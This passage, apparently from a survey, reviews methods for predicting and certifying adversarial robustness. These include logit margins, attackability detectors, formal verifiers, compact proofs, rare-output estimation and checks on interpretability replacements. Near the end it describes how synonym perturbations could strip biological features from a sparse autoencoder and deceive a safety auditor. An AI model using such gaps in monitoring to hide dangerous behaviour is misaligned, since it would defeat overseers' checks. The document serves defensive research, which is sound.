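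Gradient masking makes this problem much worse. If a network rounds its input, nearly every sampled slope is zero, so the network scores as extremely robust even when it is not. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaces the rounding with a smooth function when computing gradients, much as Athalye and colleagues did in their attack. This correction works only for masking that the analyst has already recognised. The paper also derives a second-order version of the score for twice-differentiable classifiers.

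### Ranking inputs by the score margin alone

For many adversarially trained networks, the logit margin helps identify vulnerable inputs even without the gradient. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared each photograph's logit margin, the gap between the two highest scores, with its estimated distance to the nearest decision boundary. They call a network margin-consistent if both quantities rank all inputs in the same order. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation budget, some cut-off on the logit margin perfectly separates vulnerable inputs from robust ones.

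They tested 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench. They estimated the distances by running the FAB attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, on all 10,000 test photographs. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of photographs that both quantities put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.75 means the two quantities agree on seven pairs in eight. The table also shows how well the margin identified photographs vulnerable at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The last column gives the share of robust photographs that the margin wrongly flags when the cut-off is set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

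| Networks and predictor | Kendall's $\tau$ | AUROC | Robust photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 networks, logit margin | 0.68–0.85 | 0.93–0.98 | 12–33% |
| WideResNet-28-4 exception, logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| Same network, learned pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| WideResNet-28-10 exception, logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Same network, learned pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

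For 30 of the 32 networks, one forward pass therefore gives a good ranking of which inputs will fail first. Ngnawé and colleagues also use this ranking to estimate a network's robust accuracy by attacking only a small part of the test set. The two exceptions both came from training methods that directly enlarge the distance between inputs and the boundary, which may have weakened the connection between that distance and the scores. Low robust accuracy doesn't explain the exceptions, since one of them, the WideResNet-28-10, has among the highest robust accuracies in the table these figures come from.

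The logit margin works best when two conditions hold. In the last layer, the distance to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|_q},$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the readout vectors. If all the readout vectors are equally far apart, the denominator is constant and the margin gives the right order of distances in that layer. The earlier layers must also preserve distances, up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead towards a boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest this second condition as a hypothesis, and found that distances in the last layer do correlate both with distances in the input and with the logit margin.

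For the two exceptions, they trained a small network to predict each photograph's distance to the boundary from its last-layer activations. The training set was 5,000 training photographs whose distances had been estimated by attack. This learned pseudo-margin ranked the test photographs much better than the scores did. The activations evidently contain information about vulnerability that the logit margin loses, and the small network can extract it without anyone knowing what the activations mean.

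The method is less useful for ordinary networks, where almost every input lies very close to a boundary. It also describes unaltered photographs. The altered photographs that Ngnawé and colleagues produced with FAB had small margins, because FAB stops near the boundary, and would have set off the warning. But an attacker with a larger budget could push the input further, until the wrong class led by a wide margin. Ngnawé and colleagues leave the study of inputs designed to mislead the detector to later research.

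### Inputs that many networks get wrong

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, tried to predict which photographs are vulnerable in a network not used to train their detector. They used VGG, ResNeXt and DenseNet for training and a wide ResNet for testing. For each training network, they found the smallest successful fast-gradient-sign change to every validation photograph, and labelled the photograph attackable if the change was below 0.05 and robust if it was above 0.39. They trained a detector with one hidden layer to predict these labels from the network's internal encoding of the photograph.

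To make a forecast for the unseen network, they combined the three detectors' probabilities:

$$p \approx \Big[\tfrac{1}{3}\,(p_1 + p_2 + p_3)\Big]^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \geq 1.$$

The exponent lowers the estimate because a photograph is less likely to be attackable in all four networks than in one. If the three probabilities average 0.8 and the exponent $\alpha$ is 2, the forecast is 0.64. The researchers also tested the forecasts against PGD, although they had trained the detectors only on the single-step attack.

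Raina and Gales report that the detectors identified attackable and robust photographs better than confidence-based measures did. This does not necessarily contradict the success of the logit margin, because they studied ordinary networks rather than adversarially trained ones, and confidence differs from the margin. Their definition of a robust photograph is also rather weak, since a single gradient step may fail where a better search would succeed.

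The detector is designed to find photographs that are attackable in every network. Raina and Gales expect it to miss those that are vulnerable only because of the new network's architecture or weights. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which extends the method to text, states the same limitation. A mechanistic analysis of the new network would be most valuable for inputs with these network-specific vulnerabilities.

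### Comparing them with mechanistic forecasts

Most of these studies compare one low-compute predictor with another, or with an attack. Ngnawé and colleagues compare the logit margin with a learned margin, Raina and Gales compare their detectors with confidence, and Tsilivis and Kempe compare the kernel's perturbations with white-box attacks. None includes a predictor based on interpreted features or circuits.

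The mechanistic work described earlier does little to fill this gap. In Stevinson and colleagues' linear toy networks, the margin-and-gradient estimate and the formula based on feature directions are the same calculation. Gandelsman and colleagues' neuron-based method outperformed a simpler one, but the task was to choose large, visible objects, and the simpler method was not one of the predictors in this section.

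The networks that Ngnawé and colleagues studied would suit a direct test, because most of them are public and a single forward pass gives a strong baseline. An analyst could start by dividing each gap between two class scores by the distance between those classes' readout vectors. Suppose the top class leads its rival by 2.4 in one photograph, with vectors 3 apart, and by 2.0 in another, with vectors 2 apart. The second photograph looks more fragile by raw margin, but the last-layer distances are 0.8 and 1.0, so the first looks more fragile after the correction. The analyst would then check whether the corrected order agrees better with the distances measured by attack.

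The 30 margin-consistent networks leave limited room for improvement, and part of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the attack's estimates. The two exceptions leave much more room for improvement. A forecast from interpreted features should at least match the small network that learned the pseudo-margin, since both would use the same activations.

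## Proofs and estimates computed from the weights

Proving that a photograph is safe requires ruling out every altered version within the budget, while a single misclassified version shows that it is vulnerable. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can usually take 17 levels, which gives roughly $10^{3780}$ versions. An attack tries a tiny fraction of them, and a predictor such as the logit margin only estimates whether any of the rest would fool the network. Formal verification covers all of them at once by computing with sets of inputs.

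### Bounding every change at once

Suppose a picture has two pixels, both with brightness 0.5, and a network decides whether it is "plain" or contains an "edge". The network has two hidden neurons, and $M$ is the lead of "plain" over "edge":

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad M = 0.3 - h_1 - h_2 .$$

On the original picture, both neurons are at 0 and $M$ is 0.3. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the difference between them lies between −0.2 and 0.2. After the ReLU, each neuron lies between 0 and 0.2. With these ranges, the lowest value of $M$ is $0.3 - 0.2 - 0.2 = -0.1$, which doesn't rule out an error.

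This bound is too pessimistic because it assumes both neurons can reach 0.2 at once, which would require each pixel to be brighter than the other. To tighten it, the verifier splits the allowed pictures into two groups. If $x_1 \geq x_2$, then $h_2$ is 0 and the lead is at least $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1$ is 0 and the same bound holds. The lead is positive in both groups, so no attack within this budget can succeed. At a budget of 0.2, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.1, and the network does misclassify the picture $(0.7, 0.3)$, which has exactly that lead.

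The proof does not depend on gradients, so gradient masking cannot invalidate it. In this example, both neurons have an input of exactly zero, the corner of the ReLU, where most software sets the slope to zero. The margin-and-gradient estimate would therefore divide by zero, and PGD would have no direction to follow unless it started from a random point.

Branching becomes expensive in larger networks. Any neuron whose input might be positive or negative may need a split of its own, and 50 such neurons can produce $2^{50}$ cases, about $10^{15}$. Verifiers therefore try to get tighter bounds before they branch. One way is to bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a fixed number. For $t$ between −0.2 and 0.2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ is never above $(t + 0.2)/2$. With $t = x_1 - x_2$,

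$$h_1 + h_2 \;\leq\; \frac{t + 0.2}{2} + \frac{-t + 0.2}{2} = 0.2 .$$

The two $t$ terms cancel, which proves that the lead is at least 0.1 without any branching.

### What verifiers can handle

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN won and that the best tools combine linear bounds with branching and run on graphics processors.

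One benchmark used two CIFAR-100 image classifiers, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and allowed 100 seconds per photograph. α,β-CROWN proved that 127 of 200 photographs were safe, found errors for 33 and left 40 undecided. The benchmark excluded photographs that a basic linear bound could verify, so the undecided share of all photographs would be lower. A deliberately simple entry, which ran PGD and then computed linear bounds without branching, found errors for the same number of photographs, 33, but proved none safe.

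For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a method meant to make them easier to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test photographs per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

| Data and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proven robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
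| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The best model on RobustBench has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, according to Bunzel, compared with about 35% proven here. A better attack could still lower the RobustBench figure, but not the proven one. The two figures also come from different networks. The networks trained for provability are much less accurate even on unaltered photographs, so part of the gap comes from that training.

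The undecided cases can prevent a comparison between models. At 2/255, the standard network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wide network's is between 60.28% and 74.61%. These ranges overlap, so even a long computation has not established which network is more robust.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition included networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Its vision transformers, which take whole CIFAR-10 images as input, had only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, compared with 124 million parameters in GPT-2 small. The perturbation budget for these transformers was 1/255.

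Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, although α,β-CROWN did so only once. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Proofs built from an explanation

These verifiers use every weight but no explanation of what the weights do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding a network makes proofs about its performance shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

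In these networks, the head attends from the last number to all four, giving a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. It then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into computer-assisted proofs of a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs. They had to assume that anything the explanation left out took its most damaging possible value.

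The longest proof runs the model on every input. A much shorter one uses the fact that the head averages the numbers it attends to. To show that the model is right on 5, 9, 2, 7, this proof only needs to check inputs that keep the largest number and the last one and fill the other positions with copies of a single number from the original, such as 5, 9, 5, 7 and 2, 9, 2, 7. This is enough because a mixture of fives and twos cannot push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two does alone. The number of combinations to check is then on the order of 64³, or about 262,000, instead of 64⁴.

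Even shorter proofs bound the parts of the model separately instead of listing combinations of three numbers. Some also replace the attention pattern with a single direction that represents a number's size, and bound the resulting error.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Combinations of three numbers | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
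| Parts bounded separately | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, without the correction for shared numbers | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |
| Attention reduced to a size direction | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ |
| Shortest type of proof as inputs grow | 28.3% | $2^{21}$ |

The first step cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The later steps save little computation in models this small and weaken the guarantee a lot. They would matter more for models with many more possible numbers.

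The correction for shared numbers addresses the same weakness as the split in the two-pixel example. Suppose one part of the model contributes 5 when a shared number is 1 and −5 when it is 2, and another part does the reverse. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues knew from their explanation which parts depend mainly on the shared number, so they could move that dependence into a single term. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

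They found two signs that the proofs depended on the explanation of how the model works. Shorter proofs left less of the model unexplained, as measured by the number of free parameters each proof had to fill in. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for models whose attention came closer to a single size direction, although in the clearest case this explained only about 41% of the variation.

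The unexplained remainder is the main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks. The attention pattern is a product of several matrices. Replacing the whole product with its main direction causes a small error, but replacing each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger, which makes the guarantee worthless. For example, a hundred errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but the worst-case bound is 10 unless the proof shows why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation, and suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case bounds.

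The method has since become a way to grade explanations as well as models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later applications and recommends compact proofs because an explanation must be both accurate and simple to score well. One that merely sounds right gives a loose bound or a long proof. This standard is hard to meet, though, and the models in Gross and colleagues' study had only one layer and no MLP neurons.

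### Estimating the chance of a rare output

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies estimates of this weaker kind. It came from the Alignment Research Center, which had also funded the work on compact proofs. The task is to estimate the probability of a particular output that is too rare to appear in a sample, given a model and an exact recipe for generating random inputs.

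They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. Each method had to estimate the probability that a chosen token would get the highest score as the next word. They ran each model on about four billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have found nothing.

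The first family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that favours the rare output, and then corrects for having done so:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right].$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution, $M(x)$ the model's output and $t$ the chosen token. If the favoured inputs are 100,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, each sampled input for which the model outputs $t$ counts as 1/100,000 of a success. One version of the method treats the input tokens independently and uses gradients to decide which to favour. The other uses a random walk that changes one token at a time, and is adapted from an algorithm that searches for jailbreak suffixes.

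The second family, activation extrapolation, estimates an output's probability without searching for inputs that produce it. Its main method splits each sample's activations just before the final weight matrix into two parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing the rest. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. If an output requires two coincidences, each with a probability of one in 10,000, each will probably appear somewhere in the sample, and the method can estimate a joint probability of one in 100 million. But if the two always occur together, the true probability is 10,000 times higher.

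Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ with

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1 ,$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4, so the score penalises false reassurance more heavily. Both importance-sampling methods did better than activation extrapolation. A simpler form of extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between scores, barely beat guessing the same number for every token. The ranking was the same on four kinds of input that Wu and Hilton had set aside until the methods were final. But they also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a forecaster facing a new kind of failure would not have.

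Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, so it works only where an attack would also work. Wu and Hilton give a theoretical case in which extrapolation would do better. In it, a model computes SHA-256, a hash function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function as random gives that output a probability of $2^{-256}$. With such an estimate, developers could learn of a possible failure before any attack had found an example. They could also train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, but with extrapolation it would be a new method.

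*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tries to improve both the score and the search. It introduces a family of scores that weigh missed failures against false alarms, and describes a method that reaches a rare output in stages. For example, a probability of one in 100 million becomes eight successive steps of one in ten. Wu and Hilton had noted that an earlier staged method for image classifiers still needs to find inputs that fail, which makes it closer to importance sampling than to extrapolation.

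A network can fail on many inputs even when its probability of failure is very low. Suppose each input consists of 20 words drawn at random from a list of 1,000, which gives $10^{60}$ possible inputs. A failure probability of one in a billion still leaves $10^{51}$ inputs that fail. Ordinary users may never type one, but an attacker needs only one and can search for it. To rule out every failing input, the probability would have to be below $10^{-60}$.

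The guarantees of Gross and colleagues also concern the share of inputs a model gets right. A proof that a model is right on 99.92% of 16.8 million inputs allows about 13,000 errors. A verifier that certifies a photograph at a budget of 2/255 rules out every failure within that budget, but only for that photograph.

Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use. The estimate would then cover attacks, but each attack would have a tiny probability, so the estimate would be useful only if it were accurate at that scale.

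### Explanations that hold only on ordinary inputs

To interpret a large language model, analysts usually train an interpretable replacement network to imitate part of its computation, then study the replacement's features. They rarely interpret the original computation directly. Two kinds of replacement are the sparse autoencoder and the transcoder, which imitates the block of neurons that transforms a layer's activations. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested whether these replacements remain reliable when the input changes slightly.

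They replaced one word of a sentence with a dictionary synonym, replaced all its main words, or had a language model rewrite it. They then compared the 20 strongest features before and after, dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, a single synonym reduced this overlap to 0.37 on average across layers, or about 11 of the 20 features in common. A full rewrite reduced it to 0.13, or fewer than five features. GPT-2's autoencoder was the worst case; for Gemma 2 2B's, the figures were 0.78 and 0.54, or about 17 and 14 features.

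A change in features does not prove that the replacement is wrong, because the model may have changed its computation too. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-synonym changes. Ladner and Althoff therefore compare the replacement with the part it imitates. A transcoder is $\delta$-equivalent to that part if

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h)\|_\infty \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } \mathcal{H},$$

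where MLP is the original block, TC the transcoder and $\mathcal{H}$ a set containing the activations of the original sentence and its variants. For an autoencoder, the condition compares $h$ with its reconstruction.

They prove that their verification algorithm is sound, which means that if it reports a gap of at most $\delta$ for a box-shaped set of activations, the gap is at most $\delta$ everywhere in that box. The evidence that interpretations often fail comes from applying the algorithm to particular models, where attacks give a lower bound on the largest gap and the verifier gives an upper bound. The proof does not show that interpretations must fail.

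In an early layer of GPT-2, the certified bound on the autoencoder's error was typically below 1 in every activation. Paraphrasing a sentence can change the model's own activations by about that much, so the error may be as large as the effect an analyst wants to explain. The bound grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so looser bounds don't fully explain the growth.

Ladner and Althoff would trust a replacement for a robust model only if, for all nearby inputs, the gap between the two is small and most of the replacement's strongest features provably stay the same. Stability alone is not enough, because a replacement that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable but give the analyst no information.

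They do not say how small $\delta$ must be, but the linear calculation used for adversarial examples gives a rough estimate. Suppose a later part of the model computes a weighted sum of 768 activations, with weights of average size 0.05. An error of up to $\delta$ in each activation can shift that sum by up to about $38\delta$. If the model's decision depends on a margin of 2 in that sum, $\delta$ would need to be below about 0.05.

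Ladner and Althoff reduced the certified gap by about 90% by retraining an autoencoder for one GPT-2 layer to keep its error small over whole sets of activations. Even then, they could prove survival for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. They attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself, which is not robust to paraphrases.

Ladner and Althoff's most striking example is weaker than it looks because they do not show that any real sentence produces the activations they found. The example concerns a request about how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment. They present the disappearance of the biological features as the result of a synonym attack that would deceive a safety auditor, but they found it by searching a continuous set of activations around the sentence and its variants. The same problem affects the certified bounds, which may be pessimistic because they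 cover activations that no text can cause.

The guarantees also cover one layer at a time. They extend to a whole model only if every activation one layer can output falls inside the set verified for the next. In the GPT-2 layer that Ladner and Althoff retrained, the verified set was about five times too small. They warn that a faithful replacement can still lack a feature for the dangerous behaviour, and an analyst reading its features would see no sign that it was missing.
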